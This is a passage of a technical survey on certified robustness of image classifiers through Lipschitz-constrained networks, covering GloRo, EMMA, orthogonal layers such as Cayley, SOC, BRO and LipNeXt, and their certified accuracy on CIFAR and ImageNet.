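over all the rivals i. This is the highest level that any rival could reach relative to the leader within the budget. If it exceeds the leader's score, the network outputs ⊥ and gives no prediction. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy, and since ⊥ is never the correct label, the network learns to avoid it. Leino and colleagues got better results from a loss with two parts, one for correct predictions and one that penalises the difference between the class probabilities with and without ⊥.

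Because of the extra class, a GloRo Net that certifies at ε/2 also gives the same label to any two inputs no more than ε apart, unless it rejects at least one of them. The midpoint of the two inputs is within ε/2 of each, so it must share both their labels.

GloRo uses only the global bound. Local bounds can be tighter, but Leino and colleagues prove that a global bound can in principle certify the same images. If a local bound certifies a finite set of images for one classifier, another classifier makes the same predictions on those images and has a global constant that certifies them all. Certified images with different labels must be more than 2ε apart, which leaves room for a score that rises at a constant rate with distance from the decision boundary. But training may not find such a network, and the product of norms may overstate its constant.

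In practice the global bound was loose but usable. The steepest slope Leino and colleagues could find was 83% of the bound on MNIST, about 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet. Replacing the bound with that slope would raise certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58% to 64%. The true constant is at least as large as the slope they found, so a perfect global estimate could add at most about six points.

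GloRo's loss has a weakness when there are many classes, because ⊥ depends on only one rival class at a time. Hu and colleagues write that pushing one rival down lets another take its place. Early in training, the strongest rival changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of Tiny-ImageNet images and about 10% of CIFAR-10 images.

Their alternative, efficient margin maximisation (EMMA), raises the logits of all rival classes at once. For each rival, it computes the radius within which the correct class is currently certified against that rival, and clips it to between 0 and ε. It then raises the rival's logit by this radius times K, where K bounds how fast the gap between the two logits can change. A rival already ahead of the correct class gets no increase, so the network first learns to classify the image. A rival that could catch up within the budget rises to an exact tie, and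 a rival too far behind to catch up rises by the full εK. EMMA treats the radius as a constant when computing gradients. Otherwise a tied rival would always equal the correct logit, and its own logit would drop out of the loss.

The table compares the three methods for one image, where the correct class has a logit of 1.0 and the rival classes have logits of 0.7 and 0.4. The budget ε is 72/255 and K is √2 for both rival classes, so εK is 0.40.

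| Loss | Correct class | Closer rival | Other rival | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | None |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 | None |
| GloRo | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| EMMA | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | None |

EMMA's gain over GloRo's two-part loss was small, but it was larger when there were more classes. On Hu and colleagues' residual architecture, the gain was 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on Tiny-ImageNet. EMMA changes only training, and certification still uses the ⊥ score.

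### Temperature and offset

Some networks have a Lipschitz constant fixed at 1 by design, so training can't lower L and has to work on the margin alone. How hard it pushes depends on two settings in the loss. With two classes and a margin M, cross-entropy with a temperature t and an offset u is

t · log(1 + exp((u − M)/t))

The offset is subtracted from the correct logit. It serves the same purpose as the √2cL term in Lipschitz-margin training, which is constant when L is 1. The temperature divides the logits, so it is the reciprocal of the multiplier τ that Lébé and colleagues used for object detection. The table shows how much the loss falls per unit of extra margin for one misclassified image and two correctly classified ones.

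| Temperature | Offset | M = −0.3 | M = 0.3 | M = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.999 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

At a temperature of 1, the loss gives all three images similar weight, including the one that already has a comfortable margin. A temperature of 0.1 without an offset puts nearly all the weight on the misclassified image, which favours clean accuracy. Adding an offset of 0.4, roughly the margin needed to certify a radius of 72/255, keeps weight on the image with a margin of 0.3 until it is close to being certified. A larger offset therefore favours larger certified radii but usually reduces clean accuracy somewhat.

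### When the computed bound is too low

The theorem needs an upper bound on L, but power iteration approaches each spectral norm from below, so stopping it early makes the radius too large. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), one round gave 5 instead of 6.71, which would overstate the radius by 34%. Errors also multiply across layers, so underestimating the norm by 1% in each of ten layers overstates the radius by almost 11%.

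Leino and colleagues run a few rounds of power iteration per training step, then run it to convergence after training. This is reasonable as long as the training estimates are close. Huang and colleagues show that certified accuracy can be very low when they aren't. With two rounds from a random starting vector at each step, their CIFAR-10 network reached 76.7% clean accuracy and 69.0% under PGD, but only 0.5% certified accuracy. Two rounds from saved vectors gave 54.3% certified accuracy. They attribute the 0.5% result to inaccurate singular values and overfitting.

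Convergence isn't a strict proof either, because an unlucky starting vector may miss the largest singular value. Tsuzuku and colleagues give an error bound that holds with a probability of at least 20% for one random start. If you take the highest result from 128 random starts, the chance that the bound fails is less than one in a trillion.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, verified the certification program itself. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker that proves the code meets its specification. The program uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, and fractions of unlimited precision, which avoid rounding errors. It shortens the numbers to 16 decimal places to keep them manageable, and adds a bound on the resulting error to its answer. The proof assumes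 a few standard facts of linear algebra.

They also found three flaws in the reference code for GloRo:

- To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before rescaling it in power iteration. With very small weights, this shrinks the vector at every round and makes the norm look smaller than it is.
- When the highest logits were tied, the code ignored all of them in calculating the ⊥ score. It would therefore certify an output of all zeros at any budget, even though such an input lies on the decision boundary.
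- With even smaller weights, rounding could produce a Lipschitz constant of zero, and the code then certified everything.

To demonstrate the first flaw, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the product of the norms essentially unchanged. The GloRo code then computed a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58. Within that budget, they found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, and the code had certified all 8,682.

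This attack requires control over the weights, so it mainly endangers people who download networks from untrustworthy suppliers. The flaws don't appear to have inflated GloRo's results for honestly trained networks. On three such networks, the share of test images certified by the verified program was between 0.02 and 0.30 percentage points lower than the share certified by the original code.

The verified program took 17 minutes to calculate the bounds for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 one, though it then certified each output in about 8 milliseconds. It handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Its specification also assumes that the network itself computes with exact real numbers, whereas deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic. Rounding inside the network could still change a prediction whose margin only just meets the requirement.

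### Stable predictions can be wrong

The certificate theorem does not use the correct label. Brau and colleagues point out that if a network confidently misclassifies an image, a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

Tobler and colleagues' program certified 46.12% of CIFAR-10 test predictions at a budget of 0.141, but only 35.95% were both certified and correct, so about 22% of the certificates were for wrong predictions. On MNIST, where the network made few mistakes, the share was below 0.4%. Only a labelled test set can reveal these cases, because the certificate for a new image looks the same whether the prediction is right or wrong.

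## Orthogonal layers and norm-preserving activations

Spectral normalisation controls only the direction that a layer stretches most. Differences between inputs along other directions can shrink at every layer, so a network can have a Lipschitz bound of 1 and still certify only tiny radii. If each of 20 layers scales a difference by 0.8, only 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%, of its length remains.

The margins shrink too. Suppose two images from different classes differ only along this direction and are a distance of 1 apart. The decision boundary has to pass between them, so their certified radii could be 0.5 each at best. After the 20 layers, however, their features are only 0.012 apart. If the last layer is also 1-Lipschitz, the two radii can't add up to more than 0.012, so at least one is 0.006 or less.

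All the singular values of an orthogonal layer equal 1, so it preserves the length of every vector. For the whole network to preserve lengths, the activation functions between the layers must preserve them too, and ReLU does not.

### Gradient norm attenuation

The loss gradient can also shrink in the backward pass, which multiplies it by each layer's transposed Jacobian in turn. A 1-Lipschitz layer can shorten the gradient but never lengthen it. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) calls this gradient norm attenuation. It slows training in the early layers and leaves the network's slope well below the permitted maximum.

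For two classes and a single 1-Lipschitz score, the certified radius is the absolute value of the score. A slope below the maximum of 1 makes this radius smaller than it could be. Brau and colleagues explain that the ideal score is the signed distance to the decision boundary, because the certified radius then equals the true distance. This function has slope 1 almost everywhere.

Spectral normalisation allows all the singular values to equal 1, but training rarely produces this. Li and colleagues found that many of the singular values of a trained convolutional layer had fallen to about zero. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) trained networks to fit high-dimensional cones with a slope of 1. Networks with orthogonal weights fit the cones better and learned faster than those with spectral normalisation, and the gap grew with the number of dimensions.

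Anil and colleagues also proved that if a network's weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1 and its input gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere, one can make the matrices orthogonal (with all singular values equal to 1) without changing the network's output.

### Sorting instead of ReLU

Spectral normalisation can reduce a ReLU network's slope more than a 1-Lipschitz constraint requires. For example, the absolute value function |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is a network with first-layer weights (1, −1) and last-layer weights (1, 1). Both layers have a spectral norm of √2. Dividing each by √2 makes the network 1-Lipschitz but changes its output to |x|/2, which has half the permitted slope.

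Anil and colleagues proved that no other choice of weights solves this. Their result covers plain networks with spectral norms of at most 1 and ReLU or another activation that acts on each value separately and never decreases. If the input gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. The proof works backwards from the output. The last layer's weights form a vector of length at most 1, and the ReLUs before it remove the entries of inactive units from the gradient. The gradient therefore keeps a length of 1 only if every unit that affects the output is active at almost every input. A ReLU that is always active does nothing, so the last two linear layers merge into one, and the same argument then applies to each earlier layer in turn.

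Their alternative, GroupSort, divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so its Jacobian is a permutation matrix, which preserves the length of every vector. With groups of two, GroupSort replaces each pair with its maximum and minimum, and is known as MaxMin or MinMax. It represents the absolute value exactly:

1. The first layer has weights (1/√2, −1/√2) and turns x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2).
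2. MaxMin sorts the pair into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
3. The last layer, also with weights (1/√2, −1/√2), returns |x|.

GroupSort can also reproduce ReLU, because the maximum of the pair (x, 0) is ReLU(x). *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) notes that ReLU cannot reproduce GroupSort.

The next table shows how well different activations fitted the cones. A perfect fit scores 1.

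| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sorting the whole layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Sorting the whole layer did best here, but Anil and colleagues say it is often harder to train than MaxMin.

Cones are an extreme test because their slope is 1 everywhere, which image classifiers don't need. The effect was smaller but still visible on MNIST. With orthogonal weights and a Lipschitz bound of 10, the GroupSort network's slope at the training images came close to the bound, while the ReLU network's was nearer 8. When the bound was tighter, up to 10% of the ReLU units were active for every image and so acted linearly. Anil and colleagues were unsure how much this reduces what such a network can represent.

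### Which functions 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate

A 1-Lipschitz network can't approximate a steeper function, but ideally such networks could approximate every 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with one output can do this. The main step is to show that if two networks compute f and g, a third can compute the larger or the smaller of the two at every input. It runs both networks side by side and sorts their outputs.

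However, their proof limits the ℓ∞ norms of all layers after the first, not the spectral norms. Stacking two matrices of spectral norm 1 vertically can give a matrix of spectral norm √2, so the construction fails for spectral norms. They left the spectral-norm case open, though they had not found a 1-Lipschitz function that such networks failed to fit in practice.

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, showed that ReLU is sufficient if the network has the right residual connections. Their layers have the form

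x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b)

where τ is between 0 and 2/‖W‖₂². An ordinary residual block adds its two branches, which can double a difference between inputs, but this one subtracts. Between any two inputs, each ReLU acts like multiplication by a number from 0 to 1. The subtracted term therefore acts like a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and 2. Subtracting it from the identity leaves eigenvalues between −1 and 1, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz.

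One such layer can sort a pair of numbers. With W = (−1/√2, 1/√2), b = 0 and τ = 2, the input (1, 3) gives Wx = √2. The subtracted term is (−2, 2), and the output is (3, 1). For the input (3, 1), Wx is negative, so the ReLU outputs zero and the pair stays as it is. The theorem about linear networks covers only plain chains of layers, so this example doesn't contradict it.

Murari and colleagues proved that networks of these layers can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a bounded region, if width and depth are unlimited. Their proof puts no separate limit on the norm of the first linear map, as long as the whole network is 1-Lipschitz. Existing implementations fix this norm at 1, so the theorem doesn't cover them. A second design adds linear maps between the residual layers. It has explicit limits on all its weights and needs a width of only the number of inputs plus three,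 or 3,075 for CIFAR-10. Murari and colleagues didn't test this design.

Classifiers with more than two classes need several outputs. Anil and colleagues extend their theorem to this case when both inputs and outputs use the ℓ∞ norm. In ℓ2, Murari and colleagues can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with several outputs, but the approximating networks may not be 1-Lipschitz. Brau and colleagues consider the general case unsolved.

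### Computing an orthogonal matrix from free parameters

An ordinary gradient step on an orthogonal matrix generally makes it non-orthogonal. Most methods therefore train an unrestricted matrix V, compute the layer from it and backpropagate through the calculation. The table lists the main constructions. In it, A is V − Vᵀ, which is skew-symmetric (transposing it reverses its sign). D is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the sums of the absolute values in each row of VᵀV, c is the number of channels and σ is ReLU.

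| Method | Formula | Main extra work in a convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Björck iteration (BCOP) | W ← W + ½W(I − WᵀW), starting from V | Repeated products of c × c matrices |
| Cayley transform | W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | A c × c inverse for each frequency |
| Exponential (SOC) | W = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | A convolution for each term after the first |
| Block reflector (BRO) | W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ | A smaller inverse for each frequency |
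| Almost-orthogonal rescaling (AOL) | W = VD^(−1/2) | Convolving the filters with themselves |
| Residual layer (CPL) | x − (2/‖V‖₂²)Vᵀσ(Vx + b) | Power iteration and a second convolution |
| Residual layer (SLL) | x − 2VD⁻¹σ(Vᵀx + b) | The sums in D and a second convolution |

**Björck iteration** changes each singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. Over five rounds, a singular value of 0.333 becomes 0.481, 0.666, 0.852, 0.969 and 0.999. The singular values converge to 1 if they all start above 0 and no higher than 1, which is easy to arrange by scaling V down first. Parseval networks take a much smaller step of the same kind. Each round of Björck iteration multiplies whole matrices, which took Anil and colleagues about 0.02 seconds for a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix. They ran two or three rounds per training step and at least 15 at the end.

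Another method, LOT, computes the limit of this iteration directly as V(VᵀV)^(−1/2). A variant avoids the compute-intensive matrix square root by using the Cholesky decomposition, which factors VᵀV into triangular matrices.

**The Cayley transform** needs no iteration. For example, if V has rows (3, 1) and (0.5, 5), then V − Vᵀ cancels the diagonal and leaves A with rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0). The rest of the calculation is:

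1. I − A has rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1).
2. I + A has rows (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1), and its inverse has rows (0.8, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.8).
3. Their product W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).

The rows of W are perpendicular and each has length 1, so W is orthogonal. It rotates every vector by 53 degrees. For example, (1, 1) becomes (−0.2, 1.4), and both have length √2.

The inverse always exists, because a skew-symmetric matrix has only imaginary eigenvalues and adding I can't make any of them zero. Trockman and Kolter (2021) acknowledge in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* that the transform can't produce orthogonal matrices with an eigenvalue of −1. For example, replacing 0.5 with a larger number increases the angle, but no finite number gives a half-turn.

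**The exponential** of a skew-symmetric matrix is also orthogonal, but a program can sum only finitely many terms of its power series. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, proved that the error after k terms is at most ‖A‖₂ᵏ/k!. They kept the norm of A at or below 1.8 and used 12 terms, for an error of at most 0.0000024. With the A from the example above, using only three terms would stretch every vector by 0.8%.

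Lai and colleagues introduced **block reflectors** in 2025. A block reflector W reverses the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by the columns of a matrix V and leaves the rest unchanged. If V is the single column (1, 2), W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). This is a reflection, which the Cayley transform can't produce. Computing W requires inverting a square matrix with only as many rows as V has columns. V must have fewer columns than rows, because an invertible square V would always give W = −I.

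### Orthogonal convolutions

Making the reshaped weight matrix orthogonal doesn't make a convolution orthogonal. The methods in the table solve this in three different ways.

Li and colleagues' method, BCOP, builds each filter from small pieces that are easy to make orthogonal. One piece multiplies the channels at every pixel by an orthogonal matrix. Each of the others splits the channel values at a pixel into two perpendicular parts, then shifts one part to the neighbouring pixel and leaves the other in place. This preserves length because it only moves values around. A 3 by 3 filter needs two horizontal and two vertical shifting pieces. Building the filter uses only channel-sized matrices, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on the image size, and the program can store the finished filter after training.

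BCOP can't represent every orthogonal convolution. The number of channel dimensions that it shifts is also a whole number, so gradient descent can't change it gradually. Li and colleagues fix this number at half the channels. They prove that doubling the channels then lets BCOP represent every convolution that other values of this number would allow, but this requires four times as many parameters.

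The Cayley, LOT and BRO layers instead use the Fourier method for circular padding and make the small matrix for each frequency orthogonal. For a 32 by 32 image, a Cayley layer needs 1,024 matrix inverses, and doubling the channels multiplies the computation for each inverse by about eight. Trockman and Kolter found that their Cayley layers took between half and four times as long to run as BCOP, depending on the architecture. The layers changed the length of random inputs by less than 0.001%.

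The Cayley method generally produces filters as large as the image. It therefore applies them in the frequency domain, which requires a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer, even after training. The method also can't handle strides, because skipping pixels isn't invertible. Trockman and Kolter instead rearrange each 2 by 2 block of pixels into four times as many channels, which loses no information.

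Singla and Feizi's SOC works directly on the image. Flipping a filter horizontally and vertically and swapping its input and output channels transposes the convolution's matrix. Subtracting the result from the original filter therefore gives a skew-symmetric convolution, and applying this convolution repeatedly gives the terms of the exponential series. With 12 terms, each layer takes 11 convolutions. Brau and colleagues point out that the layer still needs these convolutions after training, because their combined result can't be stored as a single filter.

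SOC allows ordinary zero padding. Li and colleagues argue that a single zero-padded convolution can be orthogonal only if its filter covers one pixel. SOC avoids this limit because a series of zero-padded convolutions isn't equivalent to one convolution with a larger filter.

### Layers that are only nearly orthogonal

AOL avoids inverses and iteration by dividing each column of V by a number large enough to guarantee a spectral norm of at most 1. If the columns are already perpendicular, the result is exactly orthogonal. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.5), AOL gives the identity, whereas spectral normalisation would leave the second singular value at 0.167. But for the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), whose columns are not perpendicular, AOL divides everything by √45, as spectral normalisation would, which leaves singular values of 1 and 0.333. AOL therefore depends on training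 to make the columns perpendicular. For convolutions, it rescales each input channel, so the program can store the result as an ordinary filter.

CPL and SLL are residual layers like those of Murari and colleagues, with the activation built in. CPL needs the spectral norm of V, while SLL uses AOL's sums to avoid power iteration. The full version of SLL also learns a weight for each term in the sums. Both work with ordinary convolutions but can still shrink some directions. For example, if V has singular values of 1 and 0.5 and all the ReLUs are active, CPL reverses the first direction but halves the second.

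*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that, in experiments, AOL, CPL and SLL layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training. This suggests that orthogonality is useful, but it may not need to be exact. In Trockman and Kolter's comparison on a small CIFAR-10 network, orthogonalising only the reshaped weight matrix gave a certified accuracy less than two points below that of Cayley layers. They suspect that controlling the Lipschitz constant mattered more than orthogonality itself, and that exact orthogonality may help more in networks deeper than those they tested.

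### LipNeXt

All these constructions repeat their calculation in every forward pass during training. LipNeXt, the architecture of Hu and colleagues, starts with orthogonal matrices and changes the optimiser so that they stay orthogonal. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W and α is the learning rate, the basic update is

W ← W exp(−αS), where S = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW)

S is skew-symmetric, so the exponential is orthogonal, and so is its product with W. The forward pass then uses W like any other matrix.

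SOC computes the whole layer from the exponential series, so it needs 12 terms. LipNeXt computes only a small change, so it needs far fewer. If the exponent Δ has a Frobenius norm below 0.05, LipNeXt approximates the exponential as I + Δ + Δ²/2. It adds the cubic term for norms up to 0.25 and the fourth-order term for norms up to 1, and calculates the full exponential only for larger norms. Hu and colleagues put the extra work at no more than five matrix multiplications per update.

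Cutting the series short introduces small errors. For a rotation in one plane with a norm of 0.05, the shortened series lengthens vectors by about 0.00002%, so 10,000 such steps in the same plane would lengthen them by about 0.2%. At the end of each epoch, the program therefore uses a singular value decomposition to replace W with the nearest orthogonal matrix. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 fell by 0.9 points.

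LipNeXt also uses Lookahead, a technique that regularly moves the weights halfway back to an earlier version. The average of two orthogonal matrices isn't generally orthogonal (the average of I and −I is zero), so LipNeXt returns to the earlier matrix and applies half of the accumulated updates.

Brau and colleagues know of no way to apply this kind of update directly to convolutional filters. LipNeXt avoids the problem by replacing convolutions with shifts. Each block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix R, shifts a quarter of them by one pixel (one sixteenth in each of the four directions), leaves the rest in place and undoes the mixing with Rᵀ. Shifting with circular padding only rearranges values, so it preserves length. Information travels further across the image with each block. Removing the shifts lowered certified accuracy by almost 20 points, and shifting every channel lowered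 it by about six.

Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a convolution on a single channel with circular padding preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Their proof has a gap. It relies on the squared weights summing to 1 and the weights themselves summing to 1 or −1, but the weights (1/3, −2/3, −2/3) also meet both conditions, and this filter preserves distances on a row of three pixels.

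The theorem still holds when the image is large enough compared with the filter. If a convolution preserves distances, its filter must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. Suppose a one-dimensional filter has more than one non-zero weight. At some shift, only its first and last non-zero weights overlap, so their product would have to be zero, which is impossible. The filter therefore has only one non-zero weight. This argument works for a filter of width k if the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels wide, and a similar argument works in two dimensions.

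Circular padding moves values from one edge of the image to the opposite edge. Zero padding worked better at first, and Hu and colleagues suspected this was because it marks the edges for the network. Circular padding did slightly better once they added a learned value for each pixel position.

After the shift, each block multiplies the channels by a second orthogonal matrix and applies the β-Abs activation, which takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. With β = ½, β-Abs is equivalent to MinMax apart from an orthogonal change of coordinates. Hu and colleagues used β = ¾, which raised certified accuracy by 0.3 points.

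The main advantage of this design is speed. On eight H100 GPUs, an ImageNet epoch took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt network with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for a BRO network with 86 million. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, whereas BRO's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which current software supports poorly at low precision.

The low precision also creates a risk for the certificates. A bfloat16 number has only two or three significant digits, so rounding could push a layer's spectral norm slightly above 1. Brau and colleagues warn that the Lipschitz bound then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, not just the final certification step.

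## Certified accuracy on image benchmarks

In 2021, networks with Cayley layers reached a certified accuracy of 61.4% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. LipNeXt reached 73.2% in 2026 with the same training images, and a larger version also trained on computer-generated images reached 81.7%. On ImageNet, the certified accuracy of these networks is still far below that of randomised smoothing, though smoothing has to classify thousands of noisy copies of each image.

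### Scores from 2021 to 2026

The first table covers networks trained without generated images and uses figures that Hu and colleagues collected for their LipNeXt paper. LiResNet++ adds fully connected layers to LiResNet, the residual network of Hu, Zou and colleagues. BRONet uses block reflector layers and comes from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

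| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | CIFAR-100 clean | 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21M | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% | 43.3% | 29.2% |
| SOC (2021) | 27M | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% | 47.8% | 34.8% |
| LOT (2022) | 18M | 77.1% | 64.3% | 49.5% | 36.3% | 48.8% | 35.2% |
| CPL (2022) | 236M | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 33.4% |
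| AOL (2022) | 136M | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% | 43.7% | 33.7% |
| SLL (2023) | 236M | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% | 47.8% | 36.7% |
| LiResNet++ (2023) | 83M | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 53.0% | 40.2% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68M | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% | 54.3% | 40.2% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64M | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% | 53.3% | 41.3% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256M | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% | 57.4% | 44.1% |

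With generated images, BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 rises to 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and 49.1% on CIFAR-100. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters reaches 81.7% and 55.2%.

The ImageNet results at the same budget include networks trained with and without generated images:

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (2023) | 51M | No | 45.6% | 35.0% |
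| LiResNet++ (2023) | 83M | Yes | 49.0% | 38.3% |
| BRONet (2025) | 86M | No | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet (2025) | 86M | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 1B | No | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 2B | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Hu and colleagues report a three-point lead for LipNeXt, but LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of the BRONet trained with generated images, which has less than a twentieth of LipNeXt's parameters. They did not try generated images on ImageNet, which might have widened the gap.

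The 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt trained separately for a radius of 1 had a certified accuracy of 22.4% at that radius, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet, but its clean accuracy was only 41.0%.

No later Lipschitz-constrained classifier appears to have beaten these scores. The October 2026 review by Brau and colleagues mentions none newer than LipNeXt.

### What the budgets allow

The ℓ2 budgets in these tables are small. A budget of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 0.65 of a grey level. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of up to 8/255 × √3,072 = 1.74, about twelve times 36/255. LipNeXt's 73.2% is therefore not comparable with the roughly 75% that adversarial training reaches under AutoAttack at 8/255. Neither budget contains the other, since an ℓ2 attacker with 36/255 can change a single value by 36 grey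 levels, while the ℓ∞ budget allows at most 8.

A like-for-like comparison requires networks that bound their sensitivity in ℓ∞ directly. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) reports that one such design, SortNet, reached 41.78% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with a clean accuracy of 54.75%. SortNet's true robustness may be higher, but the best accuracy anyone can certify at this budget is far below the accuracy that adversarial training achieves against known attacks.

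The same ℓ2 budget, spread evenly, also changes each value less in a larger image. At the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, an ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so a budget of 36/255 changes each by 0.09 of a grey level. A radius of 1 allows 0.66, almost the same as 36/255 on CIFAR-10. By this measure, the closest ImageNet counterpart to LipNeXt's 73.2% on CIFAR-10 is 22.4% at radius 1, rather than 41.2% at 36/255.

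### Layers and architecture

Published scores for different layers are hard to compare because the networks, losses and training times also differ. Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) tested seven layer types with the same architecture, loss and optimiser in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*. They trained each network for 24 hours on one A100 GPU and tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each. The table shows certified accuracy at 36/255 for the best of up to four network sizes.

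| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 66.3% | 34.9% | 21.2% |
| CPL | 65.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% |
| LOT | 64.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% |
| SLL | 62.8% | 30.5% | 18.8% |
| AOL | 61.5% | 31.4% | 21.0% |
| BCOP | 61.5% | 31.2% | 17.2% |
| Cayley | 61.1% | 30.5% | 19.5% |

SOC scored almost four points higher on CIFAR-10 than its published result, while Cayley layers scored about the same as theirs. SOC, CPL and SLL all include a residual connection, and Prach and colleagues found that such layers generally do better. Starting training with layers that leave their input unchanged, as AOL and LOT do, also seemed to help.

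Medium-sized networks usually beat large ones, which complete fewer epochs in 24 hours. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, CPL led with 82.4%, while SOC scored 78.4%. Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall because SOC is slower to train and to run.

The choice of layer matters less in newer networks. Lai and colleagues tried seven types of convolution in LiResNet, training each version with generated images. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. Block reflectors came first, but ordinary convolutions with a penalty on their Lipschitz bound were 0.2 points behind. LOT came last, though its network had only two of these layers instead of twelve because they used so much memory.

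*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reports the measured effect of each change that turned LiResNet into LiResNet++. The starting point already used generated images.

| Change | CIFAR-10 at 36/255 | CIFAR-100 at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original LiResNet | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| Eight fully connected layers before the output | 73.4% | 43.6% |
| Orthogonal weights in the layers after the convolutions | 74.5% | 44.9% |
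| Residual orthogonal versions of the eight layers | 75.6% | 46.5% |
| Better and more generated images | 78.1% | 50.1% |

Large fully connected layers tend to overfit in ordinary networks. Hu, Leino and colleagues argue that the Lipschitz limit prevents this, so the extra parameters mostly help. Doubling the number of these layers to 16 added only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10.

### The loss and the choice of radius

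Lai and colleagues also changed the loss. They argue that a Lipschitz-constrained network can't give every image a large margin, so training should stop enlarging margins that are already large. Their logit annealing loss multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability of the correct class after applying a temperature and an offset. With β = 2, this factor is 0.25 when p = 0.5 but 0.01 when p = 0.9.

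On ImageNet without generated images, this loss raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%. Changes to the architecture and the block reflector layers then added half a point each. On CIFAR-10, the loss raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 0.4 points at 36/255 but lowered it by 0.5 points at 108/255.

AOL's score at 108/255 probably also comes more from its loss than from its layers. Its 49.0% is three points above the best LipNeXt without generated images, but its clean accuracy is ten points lower. Brau and colleagues explain that AOL's loss includes a temperature intended to improve certified accuracy at large radii. When Hu, Leino and colleagues changed only the type of fully connected layer in their network, AOL layers gave the lowest CIFAR-10 scores at all three budgets.

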